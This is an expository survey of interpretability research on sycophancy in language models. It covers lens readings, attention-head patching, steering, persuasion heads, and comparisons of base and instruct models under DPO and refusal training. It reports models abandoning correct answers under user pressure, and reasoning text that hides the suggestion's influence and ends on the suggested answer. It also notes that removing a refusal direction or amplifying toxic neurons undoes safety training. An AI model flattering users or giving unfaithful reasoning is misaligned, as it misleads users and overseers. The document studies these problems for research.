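All these readings come from the position where a model is about to answer. When a model writes out its reasoning first, it runs through all its layers for every token, and its preferred answer can change along the way. Feng and colleagues tracked this process in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT, training a tuned lens for each model. They subtracted the logit of the sycophantic answer from the logit of the answer the model gave without any suggestion, so a negative value means the model leans towards the suggestion.

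When the prompt contained a suggested answer, the last layer already favoured the suggested answer before the model had written anything. This preference was weaker when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, even though the reasoning had not yet begun. The final answers were also usually less sycophantic with reasoning. On questions that Qwen had originally answered correctly, reasoning cut its agreement with the user from 38 to 8 per cent. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose internals the researchers could not examine, agreement rose from 8 to 17 per cent.

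Feng and colleagues then divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal segments and repeated the lens reading at each. When a model was sycophantic both with and without reasoning, its lean towards the suggestion grew stronger as it wrote. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the reading moved gradually towards the original answer, and when reasoning introduced sycophancy, it moved the other way. In cases that were never sycophantic, the reading stayed stable. They conclude that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and is not fixed by the prompt.

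Part of this result follows from sorting the cases by their answers with and without reasoning. A group in which reasoning changed the answer was almost certain to show a reading that changed direction. The gradual movement is more informative, as is the growing lean in the cases that were sycophantic throughout. Some of the movement might also reflect the text already written, since a tuned lens can show an answer before the model has computed it.

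The written reasoning seldom reflected what the lens showed. When reasoning corrected the answer, the model usually neither mentioned the user's suggestion nor examined the suggested option more closely than it otherwise would have. The most common flaw in sycophantic reasoning on factual questions was inconsistency, where the text supported a different answer, or none, and then ended abruptly with the suggested one.

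## Which attention heads are involved in sycophancy?

The logit lens shows the shift towards a user's wrong answer at around layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but finding the heads responsible takes a head-by-head search. In one of the earlier searches, Chen, Huang and colleagues studied models that back down when challenged. They had Llama-2 and Mistral chat models answer a question, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and then asked for a final answer. Llama-2-13B-Chat wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.9 per cent of the questions and abandoned 81 per cent of its right answers.

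About 4 per cent of heads had a noticeable direct effect on the output, as measured by path patching. One of the strongest heads in Llama-2-13B, in layer 31, changed the study's score by 5.1 per cent. The study checked the ranking by switching heads off one after another with mean ablation, starting with the strongest, and the share of replies in which the model apologised fell from 100 to 18 per cent. The top 64 heads also put an average attention weight of 0.46 on the user's challenge and the special tokens after it, compared with 0.15 for the other heads.

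The score compares only the openings "Apologies" and "Yes", so it finds heads that make the model apologise, and a model can apologise without changing its answer. The ablation affected answers much less than apologies. Accuracy after the challenge rose from 30 per cent to 40 or 44 per cent (the paper gives both figures).

The score is also flawed because it divides the logit of "Apologies" by the sum of the two logits. If the logits are 6 and 4, the score is 0.6. A head that added 10 to both would lower the score to 0.53 without changing the model's preference between the two replies. This may explain some of the smaller effects in the ranking.

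### Steering the heads that follow a challenge

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used nearly the same challenge but graded the model's answers rather than its apologies. In one of their examples, the model apologises for its first answer and then repeats it, which an apology score would count as sycophantic. They tested Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

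The paper trained probes to separate dialogues in which the model gave up a right answer from those in which it kept one. In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6 per cent accurate and the best on the MLPs 97.3 per cent. Among the attention heads, only a small group in the middle layers gave high accuracy. Some of this accuracy may reflect wording, because in the paper's sample dialogues the sycophantic reply opens with an apology and the other one doesn't. A probe that read positions inside the reply could detect the apology.

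To test whether the model uses this information, they tried steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to an activation while the model runs. They took the directions from the probes' weights and pushed the activations away from sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after the challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
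| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, by a wide margin in Llama. The MLP probes classified almost perfectly, yet steering with them did no better than steering in random directions, which shows that a probe can read information that gives little control over the output. The random directions also cut Llama's rate by 7 to 9 points, so almost any disturbance makes this model flip somewhat less often. The benefit varied on other datasets. In Gemma, the rate fell from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent on MMLU questions but only from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent on ARC, a set of science questions.

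Genadi and colleagues then compared the 32 heads with the most accurate probes against the 32 with the least accurate. While the model wrote its second answer, the first group attended mainly to the end of the dialogue, where the user expresses doubt and the model apologises. The second group spread its attention more evenly. This pattern matches the attention weights in Llama-2-13B. But a head that attends to the user's doubt could be bringing that doubt into the computation or helping to write an answer the model has already selected.

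### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues (2026) separate these two roles by patching from the plain run of the helium question into both the opinion run and the label-swapped run. The model's answer changes from D to B in both, but only the opinion run contains a user's opinion.

They first patched the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, inserting the vector from the plain run had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from that layer on. Earlier patches have little effect because later heads can still look up the answer among the relabelled options. In the opinion run, the patch began to restore the right answer around layer 12.

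Between layers 12 and 16, the vector at the last position already contains something that will push the model towards B. The logit lens shows all four letters near chance at these layers, and the label-swapped run confirms that the model has not yet retrieved an answer. Patching has a larger effect at deeper layers because each layer adds more of the user's opinion to the vector. A patch at layer 12 removes only what has been added by then, and later heads can still attend to the user's sentence and add the rest.

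The boundary between the two stages is sharp. The researchers define the critical layer as the last one where patching into the label-swapped run gives a median normalised logit difference below 0.1. Counting from 0, this is layer 16 in Llama, layer 17 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and layer 27 in Gemma-2-9B-it. Any cut-off between 0.05 and 0.13 would give the same layers, because the median rises above 0.66 within two layers of the boundary. In all three models, the lens probability of the right answer under the plain prompt first exceeds 0.4 one layer after the critical layer.

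### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment for single heads. After the critical layer in Llama, a head's effects in the opinion run and the label-swapped run were strongly correlated (0.85). These heads matter whenever the answer letter changes, whatever the reason. Before the critical layer, the correlation was only 0.26, and a few heads had a strong effect in the opinion run alone. They call the early heads opinion heads and the late ones answer retrieval heads, and they examined the ten strongest of each.

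Probes on the heads' outputs supported this division. In the opinion run, the opinion heads strongly encoded the user's answer but not the right one, and in the plain run they encoded neither strongly. The answer retrieval heads encoded the answer the model was about to give, which was the right one in the plain run and the user's in the opinion run.

Patching four opinion heads from the plain run reduced sycophancy in Llama from 100 to 13.5 per cent. Sycophancy started at 100 per cent because the experiment used only questions where the opinion had flipped the answer. Ablation is a harsher test because it also removes anything else the heads do. Zeroing one opinion head restored up to 44 per cent of the right answers under the opinion prompt, while accuracy under the plain prompt fell by at most 6 per cent. Zeroing a small group removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy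 under the plain prompt.

The selection of questions exaggerates these gains somewhat. The model initially answered every question wrongly under the opinion prompt and correctly under the plain prompt, so any disturbance could only raise accuracy under the opinion prompt and lower it under the plain one. Genadi and colleagues showed with random directions that such disturbances alone can reduce flips. Ablating an equal number of random early heads would measure this effect, but the published ablation results don't include that comparison. This objection affects the patching results less, because most early heads had little effect.

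In the other two models, the opinion signal is spread over more heads:

| Model | Total heads | Opinion heads patched | Sycophancy after patching (%) | Largest gain from zeroing one head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 4 | 13.5 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1,024 | 10 | 18.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 672 | 10 | 23.0 | 17.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 672 | 20 | 13.1 | 17.8 |

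Gemma needed 20 heads, about 3 per cent of its total, to reach the level that Llama reached with 0.4 per cent of its heads. Llama, the paper's main model, is therefore the most favourable case for a sparse circuit. All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test larger ones. Most of Llama's opinion heads also rank among the strongest early heads in its base version, so alignment training did not create them from nothing.

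### What information do the opinion heads carry?

An opinion head might copy the letter "B" from the user's sentence, or it might carry more general information about what the user believes. Chen and colleagues tested which with three new prompt formats. One used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without lettered options. The user's wrong answer was the model's own next-best guess, which another language model had checked for plausibility. In the second, the model answered correctly, and the user then rejected that answer and named another.

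In the third format, the user described an option without using any of its words, for example by saying the answer was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of hydrogen. A head that only copied matching tokens would have had nothing useful to copy.

In all three cases, eight of Llama's ten strongest early heads were also among the top ten in the original format. Across all early heads, the effects correlated with those in the original format at 0.85 for trivia questions, 0.73 for the two-turn dialogue and 0.86 for descriptions. To check whether the opinion heads were ordinary induction heads, the researchers used sequences of random tokens repeated twice. Seven heads in Llama both attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised its logit, but none of them was among the ten opinion heads.

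They propose that an opinion head carries a reference to the user's answer, something like "the option the user named", which later heads have to look up in the prompt. Alternatively, the head might carry the answer itself in a form that the lens cannot decode. To test this, they took two unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion, and patched a head's output from the first into the second. This should make the first question's wrong answer more likely in the second run if the head carries the answer itself, but not if it carries a reference, because the second prompt doesn't contain that answer. Patching an answer retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely. Patching an opinion head had about a fifth of that effect.

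This favours the reference account but doesn't prove it. Answer retrieval heads write in a form that the unembedding can use directly, so they would have the larger effect under either account. An opinion head's output has to pass through more layers, where an answer in an unfamiliar form could be lost. The other opinion heads in the second run also still carry that run's own opinion.

### "Are you sure?" uses different heads

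Many of the heads differed when the user's challenge named no alternative answer. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of Llama's ten strongest early heads matched those for a challenge with a stated answer. The correlation over all early heads fell to 0.27. Mistral showed a similar difference. Gemma gave way on only 0.8 per cent of questions, which left 12 examples, so the researchers did not analyse its heads.

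Patching some of Llama's heads from the first turn into the second restored the right answer after a bare challenge, but pushed the model further from it when the user had named an alternative. Probes showed that several of these heads strongly encode the original right answer after the challenge. Since patching them out makes that answer more likely, Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it.

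This makes sense because a bare challenge gives the model no new answer to adopt, so it can only move away from the old one and choose among the rest. But a probe would also find the right answer in a head that supported it, so the evidence for suppression has to come from the patching results. Those results come from two different points in the dialogue, and the second prompt also contains the model's first answer and another user turn. Measuring each head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit would show whether the suppression is direct or passes through later components.

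The earlier studies of Llama-2, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 all used this kind of challenge, so the heads they found may correspond more to Llama-3.1's suppressing heads than to its opinion heads. Individual heads can't be matched across models because a head's position in one model has no fixed counterpart in another.

### How the late heads choose an option

Opinion heads can influence the answer only if a later component responds to them. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) examine this step more closely in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They put a passage arguing for a wrong option before the answer options and compared it with a neutral sentence in the same place. The passages used logical arguments, claims of credibility or emotional appeals. The models came from the Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families.

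In each model, one or a few middle-layer heads accounted for most of the patching effect. In Llama-3, the strongest was head 24 in layer 17, which is also where answer retrieval starts in the sycophancy experiments on Llama-3.1. These "decision heads" appear to have the same function as answer retrieval heads, and Chen and colleagues treat the results as consistent with their own.

A decision head copies whichever option it attends to. Its outputs form four clusters, one for each answer letter, near the corners of a tetrahedron. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps directly from the right answer's corner to the target's. The persuasive passage works mainly by changing which option the head attends to. When Sun and colleagues patched in only the head's attention weights from the neutral run, the right answer's probability rose by 42 percentage points on average, nearly as much as the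 47 points from patching the head's whole output.

What makes the head look at one option instead of another? An attention score depends on the vector at the last position and the vector at the option. The researchers found that a single number for each option captures much of this choice. In simplified form, the score for option *j* is

$$s_j \approx (x_{\text{last}} \cdot u_q)\; c\; (x_j \cdot u_k)$$

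where $u_q$ and $u_k$ are two fixed directions and $c$ is a positive constant. The first factor is the same for every option and was positive on all the prompts they evaluated, so it affects how sharply the head concentrates its attention but not which option comes first. The last factor decides that. Raising it artificially for one option made all four models choose that option more often, while adding random vectors had a negligible effect.

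The persuasive passage changes this last factor through earlier heads. To find them, the researchers removed the key names from the passage ("Nigeria" in one example) and patched attention outputs at the option positions between the two versions. Patching had the strongest effects several layers before the decision heads, where a small set of heads attended to the key names and nearby punctuation. When the researchers held the decision heads' attention weights fixed, patching these earlier layers had much less effect on the answer.

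Persuasion takes a different path from stated opinions. It changes the vectors at the option positions, whereas the opinion heads write to the last position. The order of the text probably explains some of this difference. The persuasive passage comes before the options, so it can affect their vectors. In the two-turn dialogues, the user's opinion comes after the options, so it can't affect their vectors and has to act through later positions. Since an attention score compares the last position with an option position, a change to either could redirect the same late head. This is an inference from separate experiments, and the one-number description above would need to be extended to cover it.

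In both accounts, the late heads are not specific to sycophancy. They also select among web sources when one contains an instruction to favour it, and in the label-swapped run they retrieve the right answer. A learned correction to how the decision heads read the options raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points and left about 95 per cent of choices on neutral prompts unchanged. Reversing the correction lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points.

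### Heads shared with judging false statements

Pandey reports that the heads involved in sycophancy are largely the same as those that respond to false statements. In one set of prompts, a user proposed an answer and asked "Am I correct?" In the other set, the question was whether a statement was true or false. For each task, Pandey used the write-norm to rank heads by how much their output changed between right and wrong answers, and counted the heads near the top of both rankings.

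In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for sycophancy were also among the top 15 for a second task, when chance would give about one. Pandey calls the second task "factual lying", but the model only has to judge whether statements are correct. The overlap in Gemma fell to 5 of 15 when the task no longer required that judgement. Across twelve models from five companies, the shared fraction ranged from 40 to 87 per cent, with a median of 67. In a separate test on seven models, an explicit instruction to lie recruited between 25 and 74 per cent of the top sycophancy heads.

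When Pandey ranked heads by activation patching instead, the overlap between the two tasks varied more across models. The tasks shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is still more than the 0.2 expected by chance. Even so, in the model that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, the heads with the greatest causal effect on the two tasks are mostly different.

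Genadi and colleagues also compared sycophancy with truthfulness and found them mostly separate. The two properties shared about a third of their top 32 heads, and their probe directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering towards truthfulness improved accuracy without reducing flips. Pandey attributes the disagreement to differences in prompt format.

A simpler explanation is that the studies used different labels. Genadi and colleagues trained their sycophancy probes on whether the model gave in. Pandey's sycophancy ranking compares wrong opinions with right ones, regardless of how the model replies, so it finds heads whose output depends on whether the user's claim is true. This makes a large overlap with heads that separate true statements from false ones much less surprising.

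### Why silencing heads can raise or lower sycophancy

Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's agreement with mistaken users from 28 to 81 per cent. Zeroing opinion heads instead lowers agreement. The effects are opposite because the comparisons used to find the two sets of heads select heads with different functions.

The opinion heads stand out when a prompt with an opinion is compared with one without. They bring the user's answer to the last position, and without them the model is less likely to choose it. Both of Pandey's prompts state an answer, so a head doesn't stand out just by carrying that answer. The write-norm also averages each head's output over 200 questions with different answers, which mostly cancels information about which answer the user gave. Anything common to the wrong opinions remains, such as a signal that the claim is false. Without that signal,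 the model is less likely to correct the user.

Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness more than opinion. If so, Chen and colleagues' method would have excluded such heads. Patching one of them from a run with no user opinion would remove the signal that the user is wrong and push the model further towards the user's answer. The head would then get a negative score, and the ranking kept only the heads with the highest scores.

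This explanation fits Gemma-2-2B but leaves two results unexplained. If the shared heads carry the signal that a statement is false, zeroing them should also impair the model's true-or-false judgements, but Gemma's accuracy on these went from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. Alternatively, other heads might supply the same information when the model only has to judge whether a statement is true, but the experiment doesn't test this.

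In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads instead lowered agreement by 61 points. This model had agreed with every wrong user in the test, so its agreement rate could only fall. The drop is unlikely to be damage from zeroing large heads, because zeroing heads with equally large output matrices hardly changed the logits. The same procedure can therefore select heads that oppose agreement in one model and support it in another.

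The most direct test would silence both groups of heads in a single model, with the same questions and the same wording. Llama-3.1-8B would be a natural choice because it appears in both studies. The wording matters because a signal that the user's claim is false could decide the model's answer to "Am I correct?" but be much less useful on a multiple-choice prompt, where the model also has to find the right alternative.

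### Is sycophancy one mechanism?

The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B supports a common mechanism for stated opinions. The model's response depends largely on the same early heads whether the user names a letter, names a trivia answer, describes an option or corrects the model in a second turn. Mistral and Gemma showed the same transfer across these forms, with the signal spread over more heads. A bare "Are you sure?" depends on a different early group, and persuasive passages can work through the option positions. In all these cases, general-purpose heads retrieve the answer at a late stage, after earlier steps have biased it.

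Silencing opinion heads may do little to stop a model from giving in when a user simply challenges its answer. Silencing the late heads would affect both cases but would also damage ordinary question answering. A sycophancy test that uses only one kind of pressure can't show whether an intervention works against the others.

Agreement on matters of taste may be different again. Pandey tested claims with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and found that many of the same heads ranked highly in five models. But the direction that separated agreement from disagreement on these claims was nearly orthogonal to the one for factual errors (absolute cosine similarity below 0.14). Zeroing the heads shared by all three tasks changed agreement only slightly, increasing it in some models and decreasing it in others.

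Two behaviours can use the same heads without sharing a mechanism, because a head can write different information on different prompts. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, but those directions could come from the same heads or from different ones. Patching heads on prompts that elicit praise would help researchers find out which, though praise has no single answer letter whose logit they could measure.

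## How is a model compared before and after alignment training?

Base and instruct models share an architecture, so researchers can repeat any measurement of the instruct model on the base model. They need to do this before attributing what they find to alignment training.

### Measuring both models on the same text

The simplest comparison is to give the same prompts to two checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved at different stages of training) and plot their lens curves together. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this with GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, before and after using DPO to make it less toxic. They took 295 prompts that the original model continued with a particular swear word, and plotted the word's average lens probability at each layer. The largest increases all came from MLP layers. After DPO, the probability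 rose far less. Some drop was likely anyway, because they chose prompts that had led the original model to produce the word.

Both models have to process the same text at every position, which researchers can ensure by feeding them the same prewritten replies. If each model wrote its own replies, their activations would also differ because the words differed.

To compare attention heads, a researcher runs the same patching experiment in both checkpoints and plots each head as a point, with its effect before training on one axis and its effect after training on the other. Heads whose effect did not change lie on the diagonal. A high correlation means only that the two sets of effects are roughly proportional. The correlation would be 1 even if training doubled every head's effect, so the researcher also has to check the slope.

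Normalised scores can hide amplification in the same way. Suppose a user's opinion moves the logit difference by 1 in the base model and by 5 in the instruct model, and patching one head restores 0.3 logits in the base model and 1.5 in the instruct model. The head's normalised logit difference is 0.3 in both models, although its effect in logits is five times as large in the instruct model. A study of whether training amplifies a behaviour should therefore also report the unnormalised effects.

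### Patching from one checkpoint into the other

Researchers can also insert an activation from one checkpoint into the other while both process the same prompt. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, call this cross-model activation patching. If the fine-tuned model does better on a task, inserting one of its components' outputs into the original model shows how much of the advantage that output can transfer:

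$$\text{share transferred} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{tuned}} - m_{\text{original}}}$$

where $m$ is any measure of performance. This is the normalised logit difference with two models in place of two prompts.

Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes and asked what was in one of them. They studied Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it: Vicuna, trained on conversations with chatbot users, and Goat and FLoat, both trained on arithmetic. Goat was trained with LoRA, while FLoat's training changed all the weights. None of the three had preference training. The researchers used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. Some of these heads find the right object's position in the list, others pass that position to the last token, and "value fetcher" heads use it to copy the object. The researchers then mean-ablated all the heads outside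 this circuit in each model.

| Model | Accuracy, full model (%) | Accuracy, Llama's 72 heads only (%) | Share of accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66 | 66 | 100 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 | 97 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 | 89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 | 88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. In Goat and FLoat, the old circuit alone did better than all of Llama-7B, so training had improved what these heads contribute. But the test only checks whether the old heads are enough to achieve most of the model's performance. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat for circuits from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs, so fine-tuning had kept the mechanism and added about a hundred heads to it.

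Inserting the value fetchers' outputs from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned model. This shows that the original model could use the new outputs, which it couldn't have done if fine-tuning had moved the information to different directions. It doesn't show that the improvement began in the value fetchers, because their outputs already contain the object the fine-tuned model has found. Inserting them would transfer the answer even if all the improvement had happened earlier. Patching the heads that transmit the position also helped considerably, which suggests that some of the improvement did happen earlier.

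Vicuna is the closest of the three to a chat model, but it was hardly better than Llama-7B at this task. Its result is evidence that chat tuning can leave a mechanism intact, but it doesn't show how chat tuning changes a behaviour.

### Decoding the difference

A third approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and decode what remains. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 random texts and took the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. At each position, they averaged the difference over all the texts and applied the logit lens:

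$$\bar{\delta} = \text{average of } (h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}), \qquad \text{lens} = \text{Norm}(\bar{\delta})\, W_U$$

They also used Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats a series of words, then records which word the model produces next. Patchscope gave clearer results than the logit lens.

The method worked well on 33 models that had been fine-tuned narrowly, meaning on one topic or task. One was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. On random text unrelated to cats, its top Patchscope tokens included "cat" and "kitty". Across the 33 models, another language model rated between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens as relevant to the training. An AI agent was given the decoded differences, along with text the model wrote when researchers added the difference to its activations.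 With at most five test prompts, it identified the broad aim of the training in 91 per cent of the models. An agent without this information identified the aim in 39 per cent of them with fifty prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can lower its error by representing baking all the time. In support of this, resetting the activations along $\bar{\delta}$ to the original model's values worsened predictions of the fine-tuning text and, in two of three models, improved predictions of ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace.

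Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace. When chat-tuned models were then fine-tuned on false facts, the difference from the base model still revealed the topic of those facts. The method therefore suits a narrow intervention, such as training a model only to be less sycophantic, better than a whole alignment pipeline.

Chat tuning may have changed the model even when the decoded tokens show nothing. Averaging over random text preserves only what training adds everywhere, so an average over the openings of web pages would miss a change that appears only when a user states a wrong opinion. Detecting that change would require averaging over prompts that contain such opinions. The normalisation can also make a tiny difference look as strong as a large one, so the length of $\bar{\delta}$ should be reported with any list of decoded tokens.

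### Confounds

A difference between a base and an instruct model may not reflect a change in how the model processes the question. The most obvious other cause is the chat template, the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A base model may have had little or no training on these tokens, so giving both models the template puts the base model at a disadvantage. Giving both models plain text takes the instruct model out of the format in which it learned to be an assistant. If each model gets its own format, the inputs differ and their positions no longer line up. It is safest to repeat the comparison in more than one format.

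*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts four solved examples before each true-or-false question so that even a base model can infer the task. But solved examples also steer the answer, as the experiments with false labels showed.

Tokenisation is less of a problem, because base and instruct versions usually share a tokeniser. But the same word may split differently after a template than after plain text, and averaging over positions requires the positions to match. Du and colleagues mostly restricted their patching to pairs of statements with the same number of tokens.

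Lens readings also depend on the unembedding, which training can change. Leaving out the normalisation, the change in the logits is

$$h_i W_i - h_b W_b = (h_i - h_b)\, W_b + h_i\, (W_i - W_b)$$

where *b* and *i* stand for base and instruct. The first term on the right comes from the changed vector, and the second from the changed unembedding. To separate them, a researcher can decode both models' vectors with the base model's unembedding, then repeat this with the instruct model's. If the curves differ in the same way both times, the vectors have changed. Lee and colleagues found that DPO moved the weights in GPT-2 by less than 0.00001 on average, with one exception. For the unembedding, they give a limit of 0.001, a hundred times larger. The change was still small, but it occurred in the matrix that the lens uses.

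A researcher using a tuned lens also has to decide whether to train one lens for both checkpoints or one for each. A separate lens for each checkpoint learns to predict that checkpoint's own output, so some of the difference between the curves may come from the lenses. A single lens trained on the base model avoids this but may fit the instruct model badly. Belrose and colleagues found that maps transferred worse between less similar layers, and the same should apply between checkpoints. A researcher can test the fit by training a second lens on the instruct model and comparing how well the two lenses predict that model's output. Even a good average result may hide failures on particular topics. Du and colleagues found that a readout of truthfulness from the base model worked on the instruct model, but a direction for refusal did not.

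An instruct model goes through several training stages, so comparing it with the base model measures their combined effect. Du and colleagues also included models that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. This helps, but their supervised version of Llama-3.1-8B comes from the Tulu 3 project, while the instruct version is Meta's. The two were trained separately from the same base model, so the difference between them can't be attributed to preference training. Applying a single algorithm to a known starting model gives a cleaner test, but the resulting model is less like a commercial assistant.

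### Facts and truthfulness persist, while refusal changes

Du and colleagues first asked where models process facts. They paired a true statement with a false one that differed only in its subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched one vector from the true run into the false run and measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". They repeated this for each layer and token to map how much each vector affected the output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the base and instruct maps correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 on all seven datasets.

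These figures slightly overstate the similarity. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set all values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, so weak effects could not count as differences. On one dataset, a single location still differed by half the full scale despite a correlation of 0.98.

They then patched vectors between the models. The instruct model could almost always use the base model's vectors, but the base model often could not use the instruct model's. Du and colleagues conclude that alignment training preserves the old representations of facts and adds new ones. Without this asymmetry, the correlations would have suggested that nothing had changed.

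Researchers found a direction for truthfulness in each model by subtracting the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. The directions in the base, supervised and instruct models were very similar. On the instruct model's activations, a probe built from the base model's direction always scored within 4 percentage points of one built from the instruct model's own direction. Adding the base model's direction could also switch the instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as adding its own.

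Refusal gave a different result. The researchers calculated a direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of replies that began with a refusal for the versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
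|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | no intervention | 99 | 1 |
| Supervised | supervised model | 79 | 100 |
| Supervised | base model | 99 | 85 |
| Instruct | no intervention | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct | instruct model | 1 | 100 |
| Instruct | supervised model | 36 | 98 |
| Instruct | base model | 95 | 8 |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the instruct model. But it made the supervised model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests, so the conclusion that the direction has limited use after training does not hold for that model. The base model refused only 21 per cent of harmful requests. Its direction may mostly separate harmful from harmless text, and the refusal learned in alignment training may depend partly on other information.

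Du and colleagues also looked for the cause of changes in confidence by examining "entropy neurons", which are neurons in the last MLP that make a model more or less certain without changing the order of its predictions. They found the same neurons in the base and trained models, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons don't explain the change. But they identified and compared the neurons by weights alone. A neuron with unchanged weights can still have a different effect if its input changes, as happened with DPO in GPT-2.

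### Toxicity after DPO

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron has an input vector $k_i$ from the MLP's first matrix and an output vector $v_i$ from its second, with a non-linear function $\sigma$ between them. The neuron's activation $m_i$ sets how much of $v_i$ it adds to the residual stream $x$, and grows as $x$ points more in the direction of $k_i$.

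Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments in GPT-2 Medium and selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the probe. When they applied the unembedding to the strongest of these vectors, the top tokens were mostly swear words and insults. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

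The toxic output vectors were still there after DPO, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The toxic neurons' activations fell because many tiny weight changes in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream away from the input vectors that activate them. The researchers concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. To confirm this, they multiplied the input vectors of just seven toxic neurons by 10, which brought toxicity back to 0.458 without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

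In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, later revised this explanation. They applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

| Model | DPO's effect from 256 toxic neurons (%) | DPO's effect from four neuron groups (%) |
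|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 121 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 94 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 | 117 |

Most of the effect came from small changes elsewhere. After DPO, 52 to 58 per cent of all MLP neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, while the rest contributed more. The table divides the neurons that contributed less into four groups. Some of these neurons write in the toxic direction and became less active, while others write in the opposite direction and became more active.

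The paper reports that the four groups match or exceed DPO, but by its own scores they fall somewhat short of DPO in Llama and Gemma. They exceed it in the other two models, which is unsurprising because the selection leaves out the neurons whose changes work against the reduction. The selection also covers about half the model's MLP neurons, so it describes the total change more than it locates a mechanism. Some of the activation changes may even result from milder text, because the averages are taken over tokens that the models generated.

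The seven-neuron experiment is still valid. It shows that making a few toxic neurons ten times as sensitive can restore toxicity. But that change is far larger than anything DPO did to those neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO reduced toxicity by silencing them. The 2024 account's claim that the old toxic vectors remain in the model and can be reactivated still holds.

### Is alignment concentrated in one layer?

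Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, makes a much stronger claim about where preference training acts. The study compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruct version on 80 pairs of replies, one preferred by human raters and one rejected. For each pair, it measured

$$\Delta \log p = \log p(\text{preferred reply}) - \log p(\text{rejected reply})$$

and then replaced one layer's activations in the base model with those from the instruct model. The largest gains came from the middle of the network, especially layer 8 of 16, while early and late layers had little effect.

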